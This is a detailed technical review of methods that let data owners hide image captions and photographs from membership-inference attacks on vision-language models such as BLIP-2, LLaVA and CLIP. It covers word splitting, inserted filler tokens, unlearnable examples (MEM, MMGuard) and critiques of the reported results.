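Alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see an image, matters most here because large web collections such as LAION took their captions from it. It is a plain string inside the image's tag and can't contain styled elements, so any extra word would reach blind visitors, and everyone else if the image failed to load. Only word splitting and its extended version are practical for alt text, and an owner should still listen to the result, since some screen readers may pronounce a split word badly.

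Each copy of the text also needs protection. Splitting "Laguna" in the visible caption achieves little if the alt text contains the same name intact. The owner can split "August" in a sentence, but can only keep or remove a date field that says August 2004.

### Why the clean caption should stay unlearned

A model trained on the targeted version of the caption learns how likely "llamas" is after "beside *seven* two *oddly*", but the attacker checks how likely it is after "beside two". Liu and colleagues call this mismatch mis-conditioning. With mis-conditioning alone, the model can still learn the word, whereas word splitting removes the word's usual token.

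The owner alters the caption but not the picture, which is also part of the context. BLIP-2 can still learn to associate the picture with "Laguna", whatever nonsense comes before the word. Inserting words should therefore protect captions less well than splitting words, but the BLIP-2 results only partly fit this argument.

Liu and colleagues add that the hidden tokens reduce the weight of each original token in the text's average loss. If a text has $t$ tokens and the owner adds $m$, that weight falls from $1/t$ to $1/(m+t)$. For the llama caption, it falls from 1/13 to 1/18, a reduction of 28%. This holds when the trainer averages the loss over each text separately. Trainers often average over all the tokens in a batch instead, and then five extra tokens in one caption barely change each original token's weight.

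In a text-only experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much a model still learned of the original wording when 80% of its training texts were protected. They measured the model's loss on the original wording and on unseen texts. The table shows how far each loss fell from the initial model's.

| Version of the protected texts in training | Fall in loss on their original wording | Fall in loss on unseen texts |
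|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.633 | 0.535 |
| Word splitting, $b=0.4$ | 0.303 | 0.335 |
| Word splitting, $b=1$ | 0.196 | 0.285 |

The loss on unseen texts falls because the model learns the general style of the collection, so the extra fall on the protected texts roughly measures memorisation. It is about 0.10 without protection and $-0.03$ at the smaller budget. At the larger budget it is $-0.09$, so the protected originals improved less than the unseen texts. That difference could itself reveal membership, but in a test with the same budget and protected share, the attack with a reference model had an AUC of 0.494, so reversing its scores would gain almost nothing.

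Altered text can still teach a model the original if several versions are in circulation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in a language model's training data and ran membership inference attacks on the unaltered originals. With ten copies, each with about a third of its tokens replaced, the mean AUC was 0.68, higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy. With only four tokens replaced in each copy, it was 0.87. The model apparently learned the original from the parts the copies shared. The experiment replaced tokens rather than hiding extra ones, but the risk to an owner is similar, because ten postings of the llama caption with different random filler have only the original words in common. Using one altered version everywhere is probably safer.

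### Why an irregular pattern works better

Random insertion protects better than even spacing, even though chance leaves some stretches without filler. On the medical conversations, at a budget of 0.4, the best attack had an AUC of 0.695 against random insertion and 0.771 against even spacing, and the advantage grew with the budget. In the examples above, random insertion leaves "red jacket beside two llamas" without any filler, while even spacing never leaves more than three words in a row.

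Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to ignore a regular pattern. If every third token is noise, a model can learn to disregard those positions and predict each real word from the real words before it, much as it would have without the filler. Irregular filler has no such rule to learn. The explanation fits the results, but learning the rule requires many texts with the same spacing. A single owner with evenly spaced filler in a few captions would probably be safe from this problem, unless a popular tool applied the same spacing to everyone's captions.

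### What protection costs the owner

Random and evenly spaced insertion need no model. Finding the triggers takes one pass of the text through GPT-2, which Liu and colleagues report needs less than 2 GB of graphics memory. Word splitting adds almost nothing to that.

Optimised filler takes far more computation, because every round of the search evaluates a batch of altered texts. With batches of 256 and 500 rounds, for example, a single caption would take 128,000 evaluations. Liu and colleagues describe the search as feasible for one sentence but too slow for every protected text, and in their test of individual risk they applied it only to the 20 most exposed texts. They identified these using a model trained on the other texts in the collection, and an owner doesn't have such a model.

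Visitors to the demonstration page waited about 2% longer for it to load, averaged over ten trials. The drawback for the page's owner may be greater. Hidden material can confuse search engines, so Liu and colleagues suggest marking protected pages "noindex", which asks search engines to leave them out of their results. That may suit a family album, but not a photographer who relies on search engines to bring in buyers.

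## Results on a captioning model and on text-only models

Liu and colleagues ran their captioning test on a 3.8-billion-parameter version of BLIP-2 with an OPT language model. The images came from IAPR TC-12, a collection of photographs of sports, people, animals, cities and landscapes, each with a title, description, place and date. Liu and colleagues protected 10% of the 3,000 image-caption pairs in the training set, altering only the captions.

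Liu and colleagues trained BLIP-2 for 20 passes over the data. They applied low-rank adaptation, with matrices of rank 16, to the attention layers of the image encoder, the connecting module and the language model, so training could change how BLIP-2 processes images as well as how it generates text. For the attack that needs a reference model, they trained a second BLIP-2 on 3,000 other pairs from the same collection. They used 500 more images for validation.

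Of the text-only models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 were trained on medical conversations and OPT-350M on Enron emails. The table shows the best AUC among the four attacks at a budget of 0.4, with the best true positive rate at 1% false positives in brackets. None of these models contains a privacy backdoor.

| Protection | BLIP-2 | GPT-2 | OPT-350M | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 (98.0%) | 0.888 (36.4%) | 0.997 (98.3%) | 0.986 (72.6%) |
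| Random insertion | 0.984 (56.0%) | 0.695 (18.2%) | 0.986 (73.5%) | 0.852 (16.4%) |
| Targeted insertion | 0.509 (1.0%) | 0.686 (18.2%) | 0.979 (62.1%) | 0.856 (21.9%) |
| Word splitting | 0.551 (0.0%) | 0.594 (9.1%) | 0.892 (25.4%) | 0.753 (8.2%) |

Inserting the random words at the memorisation triggers instead of at random places changes the AUC by less than 0.01 in the text-only models, but in BLIP-2 it takes the attack from near-perfect to no better than chance. Word splitting is clearly the best of the three methods on the text-only models, but on BLIP-2 it does no better than targeted insertion.

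Reporting only the best attack could hide an effect of placement on the other attacks. In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Liu and colleagues report results for each of the four attacks on GPT-2 and OPT-350M. Targeting lowers the AUC in all eight comparisons, by at most 0.04.

The remaining variants fall into the same two groups on BLIP-2. Evenly spaced insertion has an AUC of 0.984, the same as random insertion, although on GPT-2 it protects noticeably less well than random insertion does. Low-probability filler, which goes in front of the triggers, has an AUC of 0.550. So all the methods that use GPT-2 to find triggers bring the attack close to chance, while the methods that ignore triggers barely affect it, a split that no text-only model shows.

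In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues describe the results as "Consistent across LLMs/VLMs". That is fair for word splitting, which lowers the AUC in every model, but the effect of placement is not consistent, and they do not explain the difference. The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 in the paper's abstract comes from GPT-2, so it is not evidence about captions.

### Scoring one caption at a time

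The figures above are for what Liu and colleagues call the sample level. For the text-only tests at this level, they joined the texts into one long document and cut it into pieces of 1,024 tokens, because longer pieces give an attack more text to use.

It is unclear what a sample is for BLIP-2. All its true positive rates at this level are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 scored items. Filling 100 pieces of 1,024 tokens would require the 300 protected captions to average about 340 tokens, far more than any ordinary caption. A piece made from several captions would also have no single matching picture.

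The user-level results are easier to interpret because the attacker scores each text as a whole. BLIP-2's true positive rates at this level change in steps of 1/300, as expected if the attacker scored all 300 protected captions. The user level also matches the situation of an owner who worries about one caption.

| BLIP-2, whole captions | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
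| No protection | 0.974 | 37.7% |
| Evenly spaced insertion, $b=0.4$ | 0.901 | 5.7% |
| Random insertion, $b=0.4$ | 0.907 | 14.0% |
| Targeted insertion, $b=0.4$ | 0.511 | 0.3% |
| Low-probability filler, $b=0.4$ | 0.541 | 0.7% |
| Word splitting, $b=0.4$ | 0.535 | 0.3% |
| Word splitting, $b=1$ | 0.523 | 0.3% |

The contrast between random and targeted insertion remains, so the odd definition of a sample can't have produced it. Luck in the choice of test captions can't explain it either, because the two results differ by almost 0.4, while the standard error at chance is 0.024 with 300 members and 300 non-members.

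The values in the last four rows lie between 0.511 and 0.541, all within two standard errors of 0.5, and each is the best of four attacks, which raises it slightly. These results give no reason to prefer targeted insertion to word splitting for captions, or a budget of 1 to a budget of 0.4.

AUCs near 1 also make defences look weaker than they are, because a large change in the attacker's scores may move the AUC only a little. A standard result for normally distributed scores with equal spread helps here: the gap between the average member and the average non-member is proportional to $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$. For random insertion on BLIP-2, the share of the original gap that remains is

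$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.907)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.974)}=\frac{1.32}{1.94}\approx 0.68.$$

The same calculation for all four models, with whole texts and a budget of 0.4, gives these shares:

| Share of the gap remaining | BLIP-2 | GPT-2 | OPT-350M | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 68% | 54% | 67% | 42% |
| Targeted insertion | 1% | 46% | 63% | 43% |
| Word splitting | 5% | 21% | 34% | 31% |

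These numbers are rough. Scores are only approximately normal, the best attack may differ from row to row, and GPT-2's shares depend on small differences because its unprotected AUC was only 0.676. Still, random insertion does about as much for BLIP-2 as for OPT-350M, so it isn't unusually weak on captions. Targeted insertion works surprisingly well for BLIP-2, since in the text-only models it leaves between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gap.

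### The loss attack and the individual captions

Liu and colleagues also plot results for the plain loss attack, which uses no reference model, on BLIP-2. Without protection, the attack's AUC is 0.80. At a budget of 0.2, random insertion lowers the AUC to 0.75 and word splitting lowers it to 0.56. At a budget of 0.01, the AUCs are 0.77 and 0.61, respectively.

These numbers probably come from an older set of training runs than the tables above, because the same five values appear in the first version of the paper. In that version, Liu and colleagues report that the attack with a reference model had an AUC of 0.93 without protection and 0.58 with word splitting at a budget of 0.2. The final version gives 0.974 for unprotected whole captions. Both versions describe the same training set-up, except that in the first, Liu and colleagues say they kept the checkpoint (the saved state of the model)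 that did best on the validation images. Keeping an earlier checkpoint would reduce overfitting and might explain the lower figure. Whatever the cause, it is not safe to take the difference between an AUC from the loss plot and one from the final table.

One plot shows each caption's instance exploitation against its exposure in a model trained without the protected captions. The pattern resembles that in the text-only models. Exploitation tends to be higher for unprotected captions that were already easier to guess. The plot's scale runs up to 2, which would mean that training had cut the number of guesses to about a seventh. With word splitting at a budget of 0.2, the points cluster near zero.

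Liu and colleagues call this a perfect individual defence, which they define as zero or below for *every* text. But in the first version they say that most protected points are centred "around or below zero", and points centred around zero fall on both sides of it. Some of that scatter must come from the randomness of training, so the positive points don't prove a leak. Still, the plot supports the weaker claim that, for most captions, word splitting leaves little that can be detected from the overall loss.

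Targeted insertion is missing from both the loss plot and the exploitation plot, and the first version reports no BLIP-2 result for it, so only one table supports the most surprising finding about captions.

### Four conjectures about the contrast

Model size is unlikely to explain the contrast, because BLIP-2 is between OPT-350M and Llama 2 7B in size and neither of those models shows it. The type of language model is also an unlikely cause, because BLIP-2's is from the same family as OPT-350M and splits text into tokens in the same way. Strong overfitting isn't enough to produce the contrast either, since the unprotected Llama 2 leaked almost as much as BLIP-2 but placement made no difference to its results.

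A captioning model is given the picture, so words for what the picture shows, such as the llamas and the red jacket, are fairly easy to predict before training and leave little trace. Most of the trace may lie in a few words that the picture doesn't supply, such as the place and the date. At a budget of 0.4, random insertion puts filler directly before about 40% of words, so it would disturb about 40% of those few, while targeted insertion would disturb nearly all of them. If filler wiped out the trace of the word after it, random insertion should remove about 40% of the gap and targeted insertion about 100%. The estimates above are 32% and 99%.

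This simple account fits the results well, but it has two problems. The first is that the proxy, GPT-2, gets only text, and in the llama caption it would select "llamas" and "two" instead of "Colorada" and "2004". If real captions behave like this example, targeted insertion should miss some of the words that matter and leave part of the gap. Filler before "Laguna" also changes the context of "Colorada" and may partly protect it, but it is hard to see why this would reduce the attack to chance.

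Filler also leaves the trigger in the training text, so BLIP-2 can still learn to link "Laguna" with the photograph.

One possible way around this problem is that, after many passes over "a *gravel* tourist", the model may give "gravel" a high probability whenever the input is this photograph and the word "a". It would then give "tourist" a lower probability on the clean caption, and the drop could cancel what it had learned about the word. The unique photograph would help because it identifies the exact filler that follows. But the same should happen to easy words after random filler. Their loss would rise sharply, and random insertion should then protect captions far better than it does. The photograph may explain why the trace lies in only a few words, but it doesn't yet explain how inserted filler erases that trace.

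Filler should disturb the prediction more in a short caption than in a long medical conversation, especially when it is right next to the word being predicted. In the conversation, a trigger may follow hundreds of ordinary words, so one nonsense word just before it changes only a small part of the context. In the caption, only nine words come before "Laguna".

If length were the main cause, placement should begin to matter in text-only models as the texts get shorter. Many of the whole texts at the user level are shorter than the 1,024-token pieces at the sample level, yet targeting changes the AUC by only 0.014 on GPT-2, 0.012 on OPT-350M and 0.006, in the wrong direction, on Llama 2. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because a conversation of eight turns is still much longer than a caption and the effect might appear only in texts of 20 or 30 tokens.

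In the first version, Liu and colleagues say that they trained all the weights of GPT-2 and the OPT models to make the leak as large as possible. They trained BLIP-2 with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts far fewer weights, so the model may be less able to store the same word in several contexts. What it learns about "Laguna" after a nonsense word may then carry over less to the clean caption. I know of no evidence for this beyond the difference in method, and the explanation would also have to account for why random insertion works about equally well under both kinds of training.

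The protected share is a less likely explanation for the difference of almost 0.5. It was 10% for BLIP-2, and the first version gives 10% as the default for text too. When Liu and colleagues varied the share from 5% to 100% for evenly spaced insertion on text, the sample-level AUC ranged only from 0.734 to 0.791.

A fault in the evaluation could explain why methods that perform so differently on text all end up near 0.5 on BLIP-2. The variants that do well on BLIP-2 share a step in which GPT-2 processes the caption and marks the triggers. If this step, or the code that puts the captions back together with their pictures, damaged the protected captions or attached them to the wrong photographs, the model would never have learned the original pairs, and the attack would fail whatever the owner had inserted.

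There is no direct evidence of such a fault, and the loss plot provides some evidence against it. Word splitting at a budget of 0.01 left an AUC of 0.61, more than four standard errors above chance if the test used 300 captions on each side. So the model learned something about the protected captions, at least in that run. But the plot has no such curve for inserted words, and the final table probably comes from later runs.

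Liu and colleagues could check part of this with models they have already trained, because each training set contains 2,700 unprotected pairs. If an attack on those pairs still succeeds in the model with targeted insertion, then the training worked normally and BLIP-2 was still memorising captions. If the attack fails, the protection is not the cause of the low AUC. They plot the effect on unprotected texts for a text-only model but not for BLIP-2.

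### An experiment that could decide

The explanations imply different results, and the training sets are small enough to test them. The basic experiment would be to train BLIP-2 on the same 3,000 pairs without protection, with random insertion and with targeted insertion, repeating each run several times. Further runs would then change one thing at a time.

Replacing every photograph with the same black image would remove the visual information but keep the captions, architecture and training method. Training GPT-2 on the medical conversations, cut into pieces of 20 to 30 tokens, would test the effect of text length without images. Training all of BLIP-2's weights would test the effect of low-rank adaptation. The last check is to attack the *altered* captions, comparing them with non-members altered in the same way. If the model trained on the altered captions, the attack should identify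 them easily.

| If the contrast comes from | Black images | GPT-2 on short texts | All BLIP-2 weights trained | Attack on the altered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | It disappears | No contrast | It remains | Succeeds |
| Short captions | It remains | A contrast appears | It remains | Succeeds |
| Low-rank adaptation | It remains | No contrast | It disappears | Succeeds |
| Damaged or misplaced captions | It remains | No contrast | It remains | Fails for targeted insertion |

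The causes may combine, and if so the contrast would shrink but not disappear. A low-rank run of GPT-2 on short texts would show whether length matters only in low-rank training.

Two more conditions would help explain any real effect. The first is inserting filler only before the *easiest* words, which should protect a caption less than random insertion does if the trace lies in the triggers. The second is splitting words at random places, which on GPT-2 protected less well than splitting the triggers. Liu and colleagues do not report this condition for BLIP-2, so we don't know whether word splitting works on that model because it splits the triggers or would work almost anywhere.

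Recording the loss of each word would be more informative still, because an AUC for whole captions can't test two predictions of the picture explanation. The first is that after random insertion, the remaining gap comes mostly from triggers without filler in front of them. The second is that after targeted insertion, "Laguna" is no easier to predict in the clean caption than it is for a model that never trained on the pair.

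### The smallest budget

The results at a budget of 0.01 don't fit the method as Liu and colleagues describe it, because that budget rounds down to zero added tokens for any caption shorter than 100 tokens.

With random insertion, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.77. This may only reflect variation between training runs, since two models trained on identical captions could differ by that much. Such variation doesn't explain the fall to 0.61 with word splitting.

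The budget might instead have applied to the protected captions taken together. If the 300 captions averaged 30 tokens, a pool of 9,000 tokens would allow 90 splits, and at least 210 captions would stay intact. Suppose that the attack kept its AUC of 0.80 on the intact captions and fell to 0.5 on the others. The overall AUC would be

$$0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.50=0.71,$$

still well above 0.61. Most captions must have had at least one split, unless they were much longer than this. The code may round up, or count something other than tokens for this method.

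The difference matters to an owner. One split in a 30-token caption is a budget of at least 0.03, three times the stated figure. But if one split per caption really lowered the loss attack from 0.80 to 0.61, then the first split accounts for most of the reduction, since the much larger budget of 0.2 lowered it by only another 0.05. This would be useful for alt text, where an owner wants to add as little as possible.

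A reader with the altered captions, or the script that produced them, could settle the question in minutes. Liu and colleagues promised in the first version of the paper to release their source code. The final version links to the demonstration page but does not present it as the code for the BLIP-2 experiment.

Their description of the loss plot also has errors. According to the text, "NP" (no protection) lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 and 0.75, but 0.80 is itself the result without protection. The plot labels those two values as random insertion. The text also gives the larger budget for this method as 0.02, where the plot has 0.2. The plot is almost certainly right, because the first version contains the same mistakes but refers to "the same budget" of 0.2 in the next sentence. These wording errors don't change the result, but anyone who repeats the experiment from the text alone could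 use a tenth of the intended budget.

### How far the results carry over

All the evidence for captions comes from one model, BLIP-2, and one collection, IAPR TC-12. Unusually, the captions in IAPR TC-12 come with places and dates. A text-only proxy can identify such words as hard to predict, and they often can't be inferred from the picture. Alt text such as "elderly woman beside lake" has fewer of these words, so placement may matter less there. The text-only results don't help settle this, because those tests differ from the BLIP-2 test in material and text length as well as in having no picture.

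Liu and colleagues overfitted the model on purpose, so their experiment can't show how much the protection would lower a leak that starts at 0.55. They also don't report how well the protected BLIP-2 writes captions.

The most obvious omission is repeated training. Liu and colleagues resample their test examples, but they don't report how much the AUC changes when they retrain BLIP-2 on the same data. The AUCs of 0.93 and 0.974 for unprotected captions suggest that it can change by several hundredths between set-ups that are described almost identically. A change of that size would preserve the contrast between random and targeted insertion, but it would reorder the methods with AUCs near 0.5.

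Word splitting has produced better results than targeted insertion so far. It lowered the AUC in every model, in both versions of the BLIP-2 experiment and at every budget that Liu and colleagues tried. Targeted insertion matched it on captions in only one table, and on text it left most attacks nearly as strong as random insertion did. Word splitting is therefore the better choice for an owner who has to decide before anyone repeats the experiment.

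## Protecting the image, the caption or both

In the BLIP-2 experiment, altering the caption left an attacker who held the original caption with little evidence of membership. But the photograph went into the training set unaltered. When an owner splits "Laguna" in the llama caption, the red jacket and the tourist's face in the photograph stay the same, so an attacker who has only the photograph can still use it to test for membership.

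It is uncertain whether such an attacker can succeed. Two recent attacks use only the photograph and reach AUCs above 0.8, but both results come from Flickr photographs that a classifier can sort into members and non-members without querying the model.

### Blurring the photograph

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that a model can still recognise a picture it has trained on when some of the detail is missing. Their attack on LLaVA has three steps:

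1. Blur the picture slightly.
2. Pass the original and the blurred copy through the model's image encoder and the module that connects it to the language model. Each picture becomes a list of vectors, one for each patch.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors for each patch and average the results. A high average suggests a member.

The attack's AUC was 0.881 on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.878 on the 13-billion-parameter version. It was about 0.68 when heavy JPEG compression replaced the blur. This attack needs the model's internal vectors. For models that return only text, Wu and colleagues blurred the picture much more, asked the model to describe both versions and compared the descriptions, which gave an AUC of 0.652.

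At a 5% false positive rate, the blur attack identified 33% of members, while the classifier that Miyamoto and colleagues trained on the images alone identified 81%.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence against their own explanation. When they took the vectors straight from LLaVA's image encoder, a CLIP model, the AUC rose slightly to 0.885. LLaVA's developers froze that encoder, so its vectors don't depend on LLaVA's training pictures, and the score can't be evidence about LLaVA's own training. Wu and colleagues suggest that CLIP itself may have trained on the member pictures. Alternatively, the members may change less when blurred because they are older photographs. Images made by DALL-E 2 often withstood corruption better than the photographs they imitated, whether or not those photographs were members, and the attack fails on them. Resistance to blur therefore depends on the kind of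 picture as well as on any training.

Altering a caption can't change the vectors a frozen encoder produces, so ExpShield would have no effect on this version of the attack. In the BLIP-2 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained parts of the image encoder, so the captions could have influenced it. But all four of their attacks score the caption, and they didn't test one that uses only the photograph.

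### Checking the description against the photograph

The attack in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack* needs one picture and one reply from the model. Li, Lu and colleagues ask the model to describe the picture, then use a separate CLIP model to measure how well the description matches it. They expect a model to describe pictures from its training data more accurately than other pictures. In one of their examples, LLaVA described a toy tractor in a non-member photograph as a real one.

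The AUC was 0.821 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.736 on GPT-4 and 0.738 on Claude 3 Haiku. These numbers come from the same Flickr source, with only 200 pictures for the two commercial models. The supposed members come from MS COCO, which contains photographs of common objects in ordinary scenes. Any competent model may describe those better than a toy tractor. A simple check would be to have a model trained on neither collection describe all the pictures. If its descriptions gave a similar AUC, the attack would be measuring how easy the pictures are to describe. For GPT-4 and Claude, outsiders also can't confirm that the "members" were in the training data.

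A high AUC also does not make a single accusation reliable. Li, Lu and colleagues set their threshold at the average score of 60 known non-members. On LLaVA, this threshold catches 90% of members but also flags about 51% of non-members, because roughly half of all non-members will score above the non-member average. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack catches 9% of members.

The AUC stays above 0.7 when the attacker's copy of the picture is blurred, noisy, compressed or watermarked, and falls below that only when cropping leaves a tenth of the picture. This helps an owner who wants to test a model with an edited copy of a photograph, but the result doesn't show whether altering the photograph before training would defeat the attack.

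An altered caption could even make this attack easier. Suppose a model has memorised the llama photograph with the inserted words and describes it as "a gravel tourist". CLIP would probably score the description as a poor match, but anyone who read it and knew the altered caption would have strong evidence that the model trained on that caption. Word splitting would be harder to notice, though an attacker could search the reply for invisible characters.

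Nobody has yet tested either attack on matched photographs. Miyamoto and colleagues tested other scores on them, including some that the attacker computes at the image's positions in the model's input. The scores at those positions had AUCs between 0.462 and 0.518. This makes a large leak from the image unlikely in a model trained on web-scale data, but it is little evidence about a small model trained for 20 passes.

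### Whether the picture helps an attack on the text

An attacker who has both the image and its caption can score the text with or without showing the model the image. *Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, ESANN, April 2026) compared the two approaches by running six attacks on four open models, two from the DeepSeek-VL family and two from InternVL. The members were training questions from ScienceQA, a collection of science questions with pictures. One set of non-members came from ScienceQA's test questions, and the other from AI2D, a separate collection of questions about diagrams.

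| Non-members | AUC from text alone | AUC from text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA test questions | 0.473 to 0.525 | 0.475 to 0.530 |
| AI2D questions | 0.311 to 0.715 | 0.286 to 0.657 |

When the non-members came from the same collection as the members, the attacks were close to guessing, and the image changed AUC by at most about 0.03. When the non-members came from AI2D, the changes were large. On the older DeepSeek model, for example, Min-K's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.409.

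Tong and colleagues describe the picture as a regulariser that masks the membership signal in the AI2D test. That fits some of the results, but when the AUC is far below 0.5 the signal isn't masked, because an attacker can reverse the score. In 9 of the 24 comparisons with AI2D, adding the picture moved the AUC further from 0.5. Members and non-members also came from different collections, so the attacks were probably detecting the difference between schematic diagrams and ScienceQA's more varied pictures rather than membership.

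The near-chance results on ScienceQA are also hard to interpret. Tong and colleagues point out that the models may have trained on some of the test questions, which would hide any leak. Another problem is that the attacks score the question and the answer choices, whereas fine-tuning for question answering usually computes the loss only on the answer. The models may never have trained to predict the words that the attacks scored. A captioning model trains to predict the caption, so this comparison doesn't show whether the picture matters for attacks on captions.

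### A worse model or a silent one

An owner who wants to protect the photograph too will find that the main methods for image-text pairs have a different aim. They produce unlearnable examples, which are meant to make the trained model worse. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, write this aim as

$$\max_{\tilde D}\ L_{\text{eval}}\big(\theta^*(\tilde D);D_{\text{eval}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\tilde D)\in\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\tilde D).$$

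Here $\tilde D$ is the altered training set, which must stay close to the original, and $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a clean test set. The owner wants even a model trained as well as possible on $\tilde D$ to have a high loss on clean data.

This problem is as impractical to solve directly as ExpShield's, so most methods solve an easier one. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they look for noise $\delta$ that makes the example as *easy* as possible:

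$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_\delta\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The inner step adjusts the noise, and the outer step trains the model on the noisy pictures. The model reaches a low loss by relying on the noise. New pictures don't contain it, so what the model has learned is of little use on them.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a case where unlearnable examples reduced a model's accuracy as well as hiding data. A classifier trained on only the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding unlearnable examples lowered this to 69.68%. If the classifier had simply ignored the added examples, its accuracy would have stayed near 91%.

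*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) found that models trained on "unlearnable" images learn real features of them early in training, before the added noise dominates what they learn. A staged training procedure that prevented this dominance defeated all the leading methods of the time for making images unlearnable.

Hiding membership means leaving both the model's general performance and the attacker's scores for the original as they would be without the pair. An invented example shows how one aim can succeed while the other fails:

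| What the model did | Accuracy on new photographs | Loss on members | Loss on non-members | Worse model? | Membership hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally on unaltered pairs | 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Memorised altered pairs and learned little else | 40% | 0.1 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Learned nothing specific to the owner's pairs | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the unlearnable examples work as intended, yet a simple loss attack identifies every member. Real results from Zhao and colleagues point in that direction, with training loss on their protected data often 10 to 100 times lower than on clean data. This doesn't prove a membership leak, because a model that has learned to use the noise might also have a very low loss on non-members with the same kind of noise.

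Protection also depends on which copy the attacker tests. Readers of an ExpShield caption see the original words, so an attacker can easily test those. An owner who adds noise to a photograph publishes the noisy version, so that is the copy everybody can download. The noise might therefore hide the clean original very well but make the published copy easier to detect than before.

### MEM and the trigger at the front of the caption

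*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced MEM, the first method for image-caption pairs, which was designed against CLIP. Earlier methods tied noise to a class label, such as "dog". Captions have no classes, and each one changes the noise in a different way, so a model has trouble finding a common pattern.

MEM supplies the pattern by adding three or five trigger words to the front of each caption. It then looks for noise $\delta$ and a trigger $t$ that together make the pairs easy to match:

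$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_f L(I+\delta,\ T\oplus t)\Big],$$

where $I$ is the image, $T$ the caption, $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the caption, and $L$ is CLIP's contrastive loss. While adjusting the noise, the method shuffles the original captions among the images but keeps the triggers in place. The noise then becomes associated with the trigger and not with the words of one caption.

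On Flickr30K, a model trained on clean pairs put a correct caption in its top ten for 46.5% of test images. Noise alone reduced this to 9.6%, and MEM with three trigger words reduced it to 3.8%. Random guessing would give 1%.

However, the trigger is visible to readers. One protected caption begins "The baked instaa bride". Choosing words with a language model gave more natural openings, such as "I was like a bride", but weaker protection.

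Protection also depended on which model the trainer used. Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models to link celebrities' faces with invented names, on data protected with noise and triggers designed on a ResNet-50 image encoder. With that encoder, the share of correct matches in the top ten fell from 80.7% to 6.7%. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, which has a different architecture, it fell only from 94% to 93.3%. An owner who doesn't know which model a trainer will use therefore can't rely on this method.

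### MMGuard and the attention between the halves

Zhao and colleagues designed MMGuard for models that generate text. It adds image noise $\delta_i$, limited by default to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, and inserts a short trigger $\gamma_i$ of ordinary tokens into the text. It also tries to control attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input counts when the model processes a token. Zhao and colleagues argue that without this control, the model can fall back on what it learned about pictures and words during pretraining.

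For $n$ examples and several proxy models $m$ with weights $\omega_m$, the objective is

$$\min_{\{\delta_i,\gamma_i\}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_m\omega_m\Big(\lambda_{\text{train}}\,\ell^{(m)}_{\text{train},i}+\lambda_{\text{bind}}\,\ell^{(m)}_{\text{bind},i}\Big),$$

where each proxy has itself trained on the altered data. The term $\ell_{\text{train}}$ makes the example easy to fit, as in other unlearnable examples, and $\ell_{\text{bind}}$ controls how the model fits it. In one version, BPH, $\ell_{\text{bind}}$ is small when the answer attends to the trigger and to the noisiest patches of the picture, and when the trigger attends to those patches too. The other version, CRS, prescribes no route and only pushes the answer's attention away from its pattern on the clean example. The search alternates between a few training steps for the proxies and small changes to the noise and trigger.

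Zhao and colleagues tested protection on five open models that had played no part in designing it. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about medical scans:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Clean data | Image noise only | Trigger only | Both, no attention term | MMGuard (BPH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 52.1 |
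| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.5 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 53.9 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 0.0 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 52.1 |

MMGuard lowers accuracy by 3.8 to 6.8 points, which removes most of InternVL's gain from fine-tuning. The other four models still gain a great deal from the protected data, although the zero scores for Llama and GLM may mean only that they hadn't learned the expected answer format.

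The largest drop in accuracy from BPH or CRS on these models was 8.5 points, for GLM on questions about scanned documents. Accuracies in that test are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions and a standard error of about three points each. Accuracy changed in a similar direction across models and collections, which is better evidence than any single drop.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to defeat MMGuard:

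- Ordinary processing, such as compression, blurring and removing punctuation, left gaps of up to about 11 points between clean and protected data.
- Cleaning the pictures with dedicated tools, including a diffusion model, reduced the gap to about 4 points. Rewriting the text with a language model left 3 to 8 points, and combining image cleaning with text normalisation left less than 4.
- Adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand small changes to its input, closed the gap on everyday photographs. But it made the model nearly 18 points worse than one fine-tuned on the protected data in the ordinary way.
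- Mixing in clean data weakened the effect in some collections without fully restoring accuracy.

A more basic difficulty with image-caption pairs is that MMGuard puts its trigger in the question and leaves the answer unchanged. In captioning, the caption is the answer, and the trainer usually writes the instruction, such as "Describe this image", so the owner has no question in which to hide a trigger. All six test collections consist of questions and answers, so the results don't show how MMGuard would work on captions.

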